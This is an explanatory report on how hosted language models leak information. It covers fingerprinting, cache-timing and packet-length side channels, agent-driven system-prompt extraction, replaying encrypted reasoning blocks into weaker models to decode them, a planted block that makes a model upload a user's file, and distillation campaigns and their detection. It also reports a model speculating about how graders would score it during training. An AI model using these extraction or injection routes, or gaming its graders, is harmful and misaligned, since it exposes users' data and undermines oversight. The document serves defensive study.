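The way a model answers is a better guide to its identity. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) sent models a short series of questions chosen to bring out their differences, such as questions about their training, requests they might refuse and deliberately malformed text. They trained a classifier on the answers, varying the system prompts and sampling settings so that it would still work on products that changed them. With eight interactions, the classifier was more than 95% accurate at identifying which of 42 model versions was answering. It would need examples of a new version's answers before it could name that version.

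An attacker who knows which model a product uses can look up jailbreaks that work on it, or practise on the same model through another account. Identifying the model is therefore a modest safety risk as well as a leak of commercial information. A product can remove the model's name from its replies, but this does little to stop a classifier from recognising the model by what it refuses and how it phrases things. To disguise those traits, the company would have to rewrite or restrict the answers, which takes time and may make them worse. It is safer to assume that attackers will identify the model.

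Log-probabilities identify a model much more precisely. Finlayson and colleagues compared outputs from four open models with the ellipse each model's last layer produces. Each output was closest to its own model's ellipse by several orders of magnitude. The test could distinguish the final version of one model from the version saved just before it. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) identifies a model using only its ranking of possible tokens, and reports that any change to the weights alters this signature completely. Such signatures could help customers check whether a provider has swapped the model, but only if the provider returns more than plain text.

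### Timing and packet lengths

Some leaks expose a service's users instead of the company that runs it. One comes from caching, which makes a reply start sooner if the host has recently processed the same opening text. If customers share a cache, one customer can learn from a fast reply that another recently sent the same opening.

Suppose a clinic sends the model a standard letter that begins with a patient's name and diagnosis. An attacker who knows the template can try the name with several diagnoses and time each reply. An unusually fast reply suggests that the clinic has sent that combination. The attacker has to guess the text correctly from its first word, so this works best on templates with few possible entries, not on arbitrary private conversations.

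In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for this weakness. They compared how long models took to start replying to new and repeated prompts, and used a statistical test to decide whether the difference could be due to chance. To find out whether customers shared a cache, they sent the first prompt from one account and repeated it from another. They detected caching at eight providers and sharing across customers at seven.

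A provider can close this leak by giving each customer a separate cache. The cache can still speed up a customer's repeated prompts, but the provider has to repeat the work when two customers send the same opening, such as the instructions of a popular programming tool, so those replies start later and cost more to produce. Turning caching off would also hide whether different users of the same customer's product had sent similar prompts, but it would make every long conversation slower and more expensive.

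Chatbots can also leak information to anyone who can observe a user's internet traffic, for example on a shared wireless network. Services encrypt their replies, but encryption doesn't hide a message's length. A chatbot that displays its answer word by word often sends each token in a separate packet, so an eavesdropper can work out the length of each token. For the tokens "I", " am" and " not", the lengths are 1, 3 and 4 characters.

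Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained language models to turn sequences of token lengths back into text. This is possible because, although many sentences share the same sequence of lengths, some are much more likely than others. The models accurately reconstructed 29% of an AI assistant's replies and inferred the topic of 55%. An eavesdropper needs no account with the service and sends the host nothing, so the host may have no way to detect the attack.

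The host can pad packets with meaningless bytes to make them the same size, which uses more bandwidth. It can also send several tokens together, but the text then appears in bursts. If it waits to send the complete reply, it reveals only the total length, but users may have to wait some time before they see any text. The extra bandwidth is usually the smallest of these drawbacks, because text takes up little space.

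Both leaks are privacy risks created by hosting itself. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer sends no packets over the internet and shares no cache with strangers. Neither leak reveals any of the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat people who observe timing or traffic as a separate class of adversary, who cannot read the content directly but can infer parts of it.

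### Hidden system prompts

A system prompt is harder to protect than a score or a response time because the model has to read the prompt to follow it. The model can repeat or paraphrase anything it can read, so a customer can ask for the prompt in different ways until one works.

Zheng and colleagues automated this process with a programming agent. They gave it 14 single-message techniques, such as role play, translation and claims of authority, and 14 strategies for longer conversations. The agent chose each technique by adding its average success so far to a bonus for techniques it had seldom tried. For technique *s*, the total was

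*r* + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *r* is the average success of *s*, *N* is the number of attempts so far and *n* is the number that used *s*. The bonus shrinks as the agent uses a technique more often, so it concentrates on what works for a particular model without giving up on the alternatives too early.

The agent had 20 attempts at each of 41 commercial models. Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts, and attempts with different techniques, produced texts with similar meanings. By this standard the agent succeeded with every model. Closed models took 4.8 conversational turns on average, and models fine-tuned by members of the public took 1.3.

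That result is weaker than it sounds, because the team did not have the 41 models' real system prompts for comparison. Agreement between attempts rules out random invention, but a model might give the same plausible description of its rules every time. It could do so even without a system prompt, since models can describe rules they were trained to follow. A high share of the models also named the wrong developer, which is another reason not to trust everything they said about themselves.

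The evidence is better for Anthropic's Claude Code. When Zheng and colleagues asked it to compare its system prompt with those of its helper agents, it disclosed its own prompt of 6,973 tokens. The helpers refused at first, but Claude Code got them to disclose theirs after the team told it to use an extraction strategy. The team could check one helper's prompt against text that others had recovered from the publicly downloadable software. The two scored 0.94 for semantic similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The method can therefore recover the substance of a real prompt, although anyone who took the software apart could already read this one.

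Zheng and colleagues also tested defences on four frontier models, using prompts they had written or already knew. Instructing the model not to reveal its prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%. A longer defence that described the known extraction techniques reduced it by 18.4%. The longer defence would lower a similarity score of 0.90 to about 0.73, and text with that score could still convey most of the rules.

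An attacker may not need the model to disclose its instructions. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a method for inferring a hidden prompt from the log-probabilities it influenced. Refusal training doesn't protect against this method, because it doesn't rely on what the model says about its prompt. A host can prevent it by withholding log-probabilities, with the same loss to customers and evaluators described above.

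For most companies, a leaked system prompt exposes a trade secret, since a competitor can copy instructions that took weeks to refine. The leak becomes a safety problem if the prompt describes exceptions to the model's rules. An attacker who reads that the model will discuss a dangerous subject for educational purposes can claim to have that purpose. The leak can also violate privacy if the prompt contains personal data.

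Defences beyond a warning to the model have their own drawbacks. A filter that compares each reply with the system prompt can block direct quotations, but it may miss a translation or paraphrase and can interrupt honest answers about how a product works. ProxyPrompt instead replaces the prompt with a version meant to produce the same behaviour without containing the original wording. This protects the wording better than it protects the rules, because a customer can still discover the rules by testing the model.

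A company should therefore write its system prompt as if customers will read it, and keep passwords and other people's data out of it. The bank in the earlier example could tell its assistant not to unblock a card until the customer has confirmed their identity. If only the prompt enforces that rule, a customer who learns the wording can look for a way to get the model to ignore it. If the bank's software checks identity before unblocking a card, the bank can publish the prompt without giving anyone access to an account.

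## Hiding the model's reasoning

Hosts guard a model's reasoning trace more closely than its system prompt. The trace shows the model's working and is usually much more detailed than the answer. Google once showed users the traces of its Gemini models. By July 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all sent traces in an encrypted form that customers could not read, in some cases with a readable summary.

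### Why developers stopped showing traces

Developers hide reasoning traces mainly because competitors can train on them. Suppose a model repairs a program by suspecting one function, finding that it works, and then tracing the fault to another. The trace records these steps, while the final answer contains only the corrected code, so a model trained on the trace can learn how to look for faults. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes traces as a prime target for this kind of copying. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google probably hid Gemini's traces because it feared such copying, although some early research on reasoning had relied on them.

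Anthropic has measured how much less a model learns from summaries of another model's reasoning than from the full traces. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports the results on SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks models to fix real faults in open-source software. A model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. How much protection summarising provides depends on the model's score before training. If it started at 60%, training on summaries produced more than half the improvement that full traces did. If it started at 70%, it produced less than a fifth. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found full traces more effective than summaries for training, on programming and defensive security tasks.

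A competitor can recover part of the difference by guessing the hidden reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which another team collected answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini on 10,000 prompts and trained a model to write plausible reasoning to match. A small open model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test after training on the answers alone, and 76.0% after training on the invented reasoning.

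Reasoning traces can also contain harmful material. Developers train models to keep dangerous information out of their answers, but they are reluctant to train them to keep it out of their reasoning because, as Panfilov and colleagues explain, this could make the trace a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. The team asked Opus 4.8 to think about which cars are easy to steal, but to output only advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the hidden reasoning listed vulnerable makes and the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

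A trace may also repeat private data. Trade secret law gives developers another reason to hide traces. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that this law protects only information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Anyone with an account can get ordinary answers, so a developer would struggle to claim those as trade secrets. The developer would have a better case against someone who had obtained full hidden traces.

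### An encrypted block that the customer stores

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between requests, so the customer's software usually sends the whole conversation again each time. Suppose an agent debugging a program reasons for a while, then requests a test and stops. The customer's software runs the test and sends back the result with the earlier conversation. If the model's reasoning is missing from that conversation, the model may have to work out again why the test was needed.

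The host encrypts the model's reasoning and returns it to the customer as a block of unreadable characters. The customer's software stores the block and sends it back with the next request, and the host decrypts it and gives the reasoning to the model. This way, the host doesn't have to store the reasoning for every conversation that a customer might resume. The customer can also switch to another of the host's models in the middle of a task without losing the reasoning.

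None of the three companies had published the details of its encryption by July 2026, but Panfilov and colleagues describe the general format. A block contains the encrypted text, a header that may name the model and the key, and an authentication tag, which is a short code that the host calculates from the contents with a secret key. The host can reject an altered block because its tag no longer matches.

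Encryption therefore prevents a customer from reading the trace directly, and the tag shows that the host produced the block and nobody has altered it. Neither ties the block to a particular conversation, so a customer can copy it unchanged into another one and the tag will still be valid. The host's system also has to decrypt the reasoning so that the model can read it as ordinary text, and the model can then repeat it, just as it can repeat a system prompt.

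### Using a weaker model to read a stronger one's reasoning

In May 2026 a researcher named Green warned the companies that customers could replay blocks out of order or in a different session. According to Green, the companies did not acknowledge any security implications. In August, Panfilov and colleagues reported that blocks also worked in other users' accounts and, with some exceptions, in other models from the same company. Each company appeared to be using a single key for all of its blocks.

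| Company | Which models could read which blocks, July 2026 | Weaker model the team used |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every Claude model tested could read the others' blocks, except those from Fable 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | The GPT-5.6 models could read one another's blocks and those of earlier models, but earlier models could not read theirs | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Google | Every Gemini model tested could read the others' blocks | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

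The team used this to get around the safeguards on the strongest models. They asked a strong model a question and saved the encrypted block that came with the answer. They then put the block in a new conversation with a weaker model from the same company, as if it were that model's own reasoning, and got the weaker model to write out its contents. Companies train their best models heavily to refuse such requests, but their cheap models often have weaker defences. One fixed prompt was enough for Haiku 4.5, while Luna needed varied prompts and repeated attempts.

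The strong model never received a suspicious request, so a host that monitored only its best models would have missed the attack. The attack was also cheap. The team estimated that Haiku could decode 10,000 traces for about $720, or roughly seven cents each. An attacker who used blocks that other people had published would not have to pay for the original reasoning.

The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared lengths. They gave the strong models 120 competitive programming problems and recorded how many reasoning tokens the API reported for each. They then fed the recovered text back to the model that had produced the original trace and counted the tokens in the text. The two counts were close for most problems, which makes it unlikely that the weaker models were merely summarising, though the recovered text could still contain wrong words.

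Blocks from other people's conversations provided better evidence. Developers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents, which can include the encrypted blocks. The team collected 6,708 of these sessions from the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. They recovered 367 pieces of personal data and 182 credentials. Some came from benchmarks that use invented people, but real users' sessions yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. An AI model labelled the data, so the counts may include mistakes.

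Only 0.3% of the blocks contained private information, but a session can have dozens of blocks, and 4.9% of sessions leaked some. In a separate count of genuine users' sessions, 640 of 704 sensitive items also appeared in the visible conversation, and 64 did not. The 640 matches are strong evidence that the recovered text was real, because a model that saw only the block could hardly have guessed a stranger's password.

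Some of the 64 may have come from a memory feature that carries information between conversations. Others probably remained in the block after the user had deleted the visible copy. Users often caused leaks when they asked an agent to remove private data from a session before publication, because the model would list the items to remove in its hidden reasoning. The record then looked clean, but the user couldn't see the remaining copy and could remove it only by deleting every block.

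An attacker could also use a block to deliver instructions. The team got a model to reason itself into accepting a malicious instruction, saved the block and inserted it into an unrelated conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. When they asked Sol for a script to edit a presentation, it wrote one that also uploaded the file to an outside server. A monitor that read the visible conversation would have found nothing wrong, and the tag was valid because OpenAI's own system had produced the block. Someone who resumed a published agent session could unknowingly pick up such an instruction.

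The team reported all this to the companies before publishing, and its attacks then stopped working. Others had already used the flaw. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had detected a large copying campaign in July that moved blocks between conversations in the same way. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI stressed that the operators "did not break our encryption". They didn't need to, because OpenAI's servers decrypted the blocks for them.

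### Tying a block to its conversation

Panfilov and colleagues suggest two main fixes. A host can keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer only a random identifier, which leaves nothing to copy. This requires more storage and makes the API more complicated. Alternatively, the host can keep sending encrypted blocks but tie each one to the conversation and user it came from.

The host includes the user's identity and the preceding conversation when it calculates the authentication tag. When the block comes back, the host recalculates the tag using the conversation sent with it. If someone has changed an earlier message or moved the block to another account, the tags don't match and the host refuses to decrypt the block.

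According to *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic support page for developers, the API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they do not match. The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most copying there, but a copier with an older account can still edit conversations on those four models.

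A separate check on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 lets the model read a reasoning block only when the request comes from the account that created it or a linked account. Otherwise, the API drops the block and continues without it. This protects people who accidentally publish their sessions, and it should also stop a planted block from reaching a victim in another organisation. Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from its advanced models to weaker ones, which closes the route through Haiku.

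Honest developers also edit conversations. An agent that works for hours can fill the model's context (the maximum amount of text the model can read at once), so the developer's software may replace the oldest messages with a summary. The later blocks then no longer match the messages before them. Software that inserts reminders into earlier messages or changes the agent's tools partway through a task can cause the same error.

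A developer can ask the API to drop the affected blocks, but the model then has to continue without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes, which the developer pays for. The company offers its own beta features for summarising conversations and changing tools. These solve the problem for many developers but make those developers more dependent on one host's software. Keeping conversations unchanged does, however, make better use of the cache, so replies cost less and arrive sooner.

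OpenAI's API similarly discards the reasoning that follows any message a customer has edited, according to O’Shei. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI chose to test, but someone who can keep trying would still succeed about once in 500 attempts at the lower rate.

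Binding cannot stop a customer from asking a model to repeat its reasoning within the original conversation, so hosts also use refusal training and filters. Anthropic reports that its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, and it tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the true reduction could be smaller if some copiers have switched to methods it has not noticed.

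### Reasoning in other parts of a reply

One such method uses tools rather than encrypted blocks. APIs let customers define tools, such as a search function, and the model fills in each tool's fields with text that the customer can read. In *Capable yet Parsimonious* (September 2026), Luo, Ren and colleagues gave models a tool whose only field was for intermediate reasoning. They switched off the built-in reasoning where they could. GPT-6 Astra does not allow this, so they used its lowest setting.

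The models wrote out their working in the new field, and it helped them almost as much as their hidden reasoning did. These are the scores on 80 competition mathematics problems:

| Model | Reasoning off | Built-in reasoning | Reasoning in the tool field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
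| GPT-6 Astra | Not available | 97.5% | 93.8% |

Results on programming problems were similar. The tool helped Opus 4.8 less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. The model's score rose from 24% to 27% with the tool, compared with 33% with its built-in reasoning. With only 100 questions, a few lucky answers could account for much of that difference.

The scores show that the text helped the models, but not that it matches what they would have written in private. A model may also reach an answer first and then write a plausible justification. To check for a match, Luo and colleagues tried the method on two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, whose normal reasoning anyone can read. The text it produced shared much of its vocabulary with that reasoning and had a broadly similar structure. This supports using the method to study closed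 models, although there is no direct way to confirm that the resemblance holds for them.

Reasoning that leads to correct answers could be good training material for a competitor wherever the model writes it, and hosts will find it hard to stop competitors from collecting it. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's filters now scan the text that models put into tools. But a filter that looks for copied reasoning may have nothing to compare that text with if the built-in reasoning is off. A host could forbid models to show their working anywhere, but many people use them to see how to solve a problem.

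### What customers and researchers cannot inspect

Some of the drawbacks of hiding the reasoning fall on customers, who store text they cannot read and pay for its tokens. A company that has to delete a person's data from its records cannot search the blocks of hidden reasoning for that person's name. Panfilov and colleagues recommend removing every block before publishing a session that might have handled private information, but doing so prevents other researchers from resuming the work where it stopped.

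O'Shei argues that customers also need traces to supervise agents. The first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions often appears in its reasoning, and someone who can read it may be able to intervene before the agent deletes a database. A summary may omit that sign because it is shorter by design, and the customer cannot check it against the original. O'Shei accepts that traces are not completely reliable either, since a model's stated reasons may differ from what determined its behaviour.

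Developers use the full traces for this kind of supervision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that, during training, the model's reasoning increasingly included speculation about how a grader would score its work, sometimes without any clear sign that it was being graded. Anthropic was concerned that the model might be trying to appear successful instead of doing the task well. An outsider who saw only the final answers might notice nothing unusual, because a model that has learned what graders like will produce work that looks good. The public knows about the problem because Anthropic chose to report it.

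Outsiders also cannot tell how readable the traces are. Panfilov and colleagues decoded models' reasoning and found garbled passages more often in GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, than in Claude or Gemini. Developers who rely on reading traces to catch misbehaviour have a weaker safeguard if the model writes in fragments. A fluent summary can hide this problem completely, and the researchers could observe it only by exploiting a flaw that the companies have since fixed.

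Luo and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra's working was unusually terse, with simple steps left out. They note that this agrees with OpenAI's system card, which says the model has less need to put its reasoning into words. They add that a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. A hospital or court that has to justify a conclusion step by step cannot do so with only an answer and a summary.

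There is still a safety reason to hide traces from the public. If every customer could read them, a developer would face pressure to train out anything offensive, dangerous or embarrassing. The model might then learn to write presentable reasoning while behaving as before, and the developer could no longer use the traces to notice the problem. Summaries avoid some of this pressure. They show a customer roughly how the model approached a task, leave out harmful details and give competitors less to train on.

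None of these reasons requires hiding the traces from everyone outside the company. A competitor needs them in bulk, but a researcher studying whether a model tries to please its graders could learn a lot from a few hundred. The host could let vetted researchers read traces on its own machines without taking copies, in line with Shevlane's proposals for researcher access. Researchers who wrote their own prompts would not see customers' data.

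Such access would carry some risk, since a researcher could pass on what they read or lose control of an account. The host would also have to pay for vetting and supervision. The access would have little value as a check on the host if the host could exclude its critics, so an independent body could choose the researchers, and the host could object only on specific security grounds.

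## Copying a hosted model through its answers

A competitor can train on a hosted model's answers without ever seeing its hidden reasoning. This form of distillation requires only accounts and a large number of prompts, with no break-in and often no jailbreak. A host that sells access cannot prevent it entirely, because the answers most useful to customers are also the most useful for training.

### From prompts to a new model

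Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". The student is usually already capable, so the copier only has to add the skills the student lacks.

Suppose a company wants its model to repair software. It first chooses its prompts, perhaps 100,000 real faults from public code. It sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. It then filters the replies by running each repaired program and discarding those that still fail, along with refusals and duplicates. Finally, it trains the student to predict the remaining replies one token at a time. The training software scores each prediction as

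loss = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's actual next token. If the student gave that token a 10% chance, the loss is about 2.3. If it gave it a 50% chance, the loss is about 0.7. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss over millions of tokens.

The student does not get the teacher's weights, and its size and architecture may be different. It learns to behave like the teacher on the kinds of prompt the copier chose. If the host returns log-probabilities, the copier needs fewer examples, because each answer also shows how likely the teacher was to produce other tokens.

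A copier can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers to a problem, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and training makes the student more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring ones. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of examples. Hiding the teacher's reasoning does little to prevent this kind of copying, because the copier needs only the scores.

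Most of a hosted model's safeguards do not carry over to a copy trained on its answers. The filters are separate software, so they never appear in the answers. The model's refusals do appear, but the copier can delete them or avoid prompts that provoke them. Even a copy trained only on harmless answers may be usable for harm, since a model that has learned to find faults in order to fix them can also find faults to exploit. A copier could add its own refusal training and filters, but Anthropic argues that companies have released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to their abilities. It cites the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, which it accuses of copying the cyber skills of leading American models.

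### From copied style to copied skills

Early results suggested that hosts had little to fear from this kind of copying. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. The models learned ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. Human raters found their answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied data did not cover well.

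That finding no longer describes the best copies. The student that Anthropic trained on Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning traces fixed most of the faults in a test of real software. The repaired code had to run, so the student could not have succeeded by sounding confident. Today's students start from much stronger models, and their teachers' output includes worked solutions that software can check.

Copiers also collect far more data than Gudibande and colleagues, who used at most 150 million tokens. Anthropic has attributed 151 million exchanges to a single company. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, that company would have collected about 1,000 times as many tokens.

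A student model probably still learns best what the copier asked about, as one part of the 2023 result showed. The campaigns that American companies have described fit this pattern, since they concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as programming and tool use.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In September it described a much larger operation, which it attributed to Alibaba. On September 30, OpenAI described a campaign targeting its models' hidden reasoning.

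| Company accused | Accuser and date | Traffic the accuser counted | What the copiers sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Agents, programming, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | Over 13 million exchanges | Programming agents, tool use |
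| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
| Moonshot AI (for part of the activity) | OpenAI, September | 16,000 prompts on July 24 and 25 | Hidden reasoning |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three that Anthropic described in February, but it copied Claude in several ways. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training material without access to the real reasoning trace. Others asked Claude to grade answers. Still others asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that DeepSeek could train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

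Anthropic caught MiniMax copying Claude before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A competitor can therefore start copying a developer's newest model within about a day of its public release.

The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that the traffic attributed to Alibaba in the September figure peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of up to about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. In the same report, Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories in all, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic says the only case in the report involving its Fable or Mythos models was distillation.

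The campaign against OpenAI spread its requests across accounts more thinly than the Alibaba campaign did. Johnson reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. A limit on requests per account would have slowed the Alibaba traffic but would hardly have affected this campaign.

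In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added their own accusations in a joint advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Fable 5 had been on public sale only since June, and the shutdown took up part of that time.

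### Transfer stations and second-hand conversations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese laboratory that wants to use it needs an intermediary. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". A reseller opens or buys many accounts in permitted countries and gives its customers a single address for their requests. It forwards each request through one of the accounts and returns the reply. The host sees the reseller's account and network address and may never learn who sent the request.

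These networks are hard to shut down because when a host bans one account, the reseller's software switches to another account, cloud company or route. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The agencies also say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. For heavy use, a flat monthly fee can be much cheaper than paying per token.

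A reseller can also keep its customers' conversations and sell them. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of the Hacker News article, lists buying these transcripts among the methods Anthropic described. Some laboratories also sent Claude their users' conversations with their own models, or secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. This gives the laboratory realistic prompts and expert answers, but its customers may not know that their words have gone to another company.

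These methods weaken a host's defences more than the number of fake accounts does. A person who buys resold access to fix a program sends a genuine request. The request becomes part of a copying campaign only when the reseller sells the transcript, and the host cannot see that sale.

### How good the evidence is

The accused companies have said little in public that outsiders could use to test these accounts. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but reported no reply. DeepSeek did answer an earlier version of the accusation in 2025. Its researchers told referees at *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from the web, which contains AI-written text. Their reply does not address the later accusations about Claude.

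The accusers have published conclusions and totals but not the records behind them. Anthropic says it identified the three companies in its February account with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These kinds of evidence are strong if Anthropic has interpreted them correctly. OpenAI gave no technical basis for linking the July campaign to people working for Moonshot and told Johnson it was withholding more information "for security reasons".

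Some entries in the agencies' advisory suggest that the agencies did not check carefully which models each company could have copied or was free to use. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models copied. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These entries do not disprove the main accusation.

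The volume of copied text cannot establish the advisory's broadest claim, that distillation forms the core of Chinese AI development. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that models typically learn from trillions of tokens before any specialised training. Even 10 billion copied tokens would be 1% or less of that total. A small set of excellent examples can improve a model greatly, but to learn from those examples, the companies must also have trained strong models of their own.

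Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is legitimate and that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to fake accounts, breaches of its terms and evasion of its regional restrictions. The boundary is still not always clear. The agencies count MiniMax's use of Claude Code to write its own software among its offences, although programmers commonly use the tool for that purpose.

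The accusers also benefit if people believe them. Moonshot's Kimi competes with their paid products and is free or cheap to use. Anthropic has long supported controls on exports of advanced chips to China. It argues that copying explains why Chinese developers appear to have advanced despite the controls, and that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips. This may be true, but it lets Anthropic treat Chinese progress as support for a policy it already favoured. These interests are a good reason to want the underlying records, but they do not justify dismissing the accusations, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other and report similar behaviour.

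### Finding a copier in ordinary traffic

A single request from someone copying a model usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any bank might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all focused on the same narrow skill.

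Hosts therefore look for connections among accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately and for personal subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, because when a copier spreads requests among them, each has a record of only some of the requests. Anthropic has tightened verification for the student, security research and start-up programmes, which copiers abused most often.

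Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a way to find copying from the text of requests alone. Their software turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a batch of new requests, *T*, with a batch of normal past requests, *N*:

*D* = *S*(*N*, *N*) + *S*(*T*, *T*) − 2*S*(*N*, *T*)

Here *S* is the average similarity between pairs of requests, one from each batch named in the brackets. If the new requests resemble the old ones as much as the old ones resemble each other, all three averages are equal, say 0.30, and *D* is zero. If a copier has filled the new batch with similar prompts, the average within it might rise to 0.50 while the average between the batches falls to 0.28. *D* is then 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.28, or 0.24. The software raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold set by comparing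 normal batches with each other, so the host needs no examples of copying.

The team tried this on 14 combinations of normal and copying traffic, in batches of 1,500 requests:

| Copier's share of the batch | Batches that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

These are good results for such a simple method, but a large host would have to group its traffic before using it. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and a copier sends 3 million of them. That is 0.3% of the traffic, far below the level at which the detector works. The service would also have to check about 667,000 batches a day, and a 0.3% false alarm rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms. If the host first groups accounts that share a payment card or network, the copier's share of the suspicious groups may be high enough to detect.

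The detector also needs a clean record of normal traffic. When the team made copying requests 5% of that record, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%, and the detector found almost none of the batches in which 5% of requests came from a copier. This is a serious problem for a host whose past traffic contains months of unnoticed copying.

Copiers can try to make their prompts look more normal. In one test, this reduced detection from 84% to 70% when their prompts made up 5% of the batch, but made no difference at 10% or more. It also made the copy worse, lowering its accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive from 76.4% to 67.4%. Liu and colleagues did not test long conversations, requests that use tools, traffic from a commercial service or resold transcripts. Resold transcripts would be particularly hard to detect, because the detector looks for unusual requests and the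 requests in them would come from ordinary users.

### What fell by 90 to 99%

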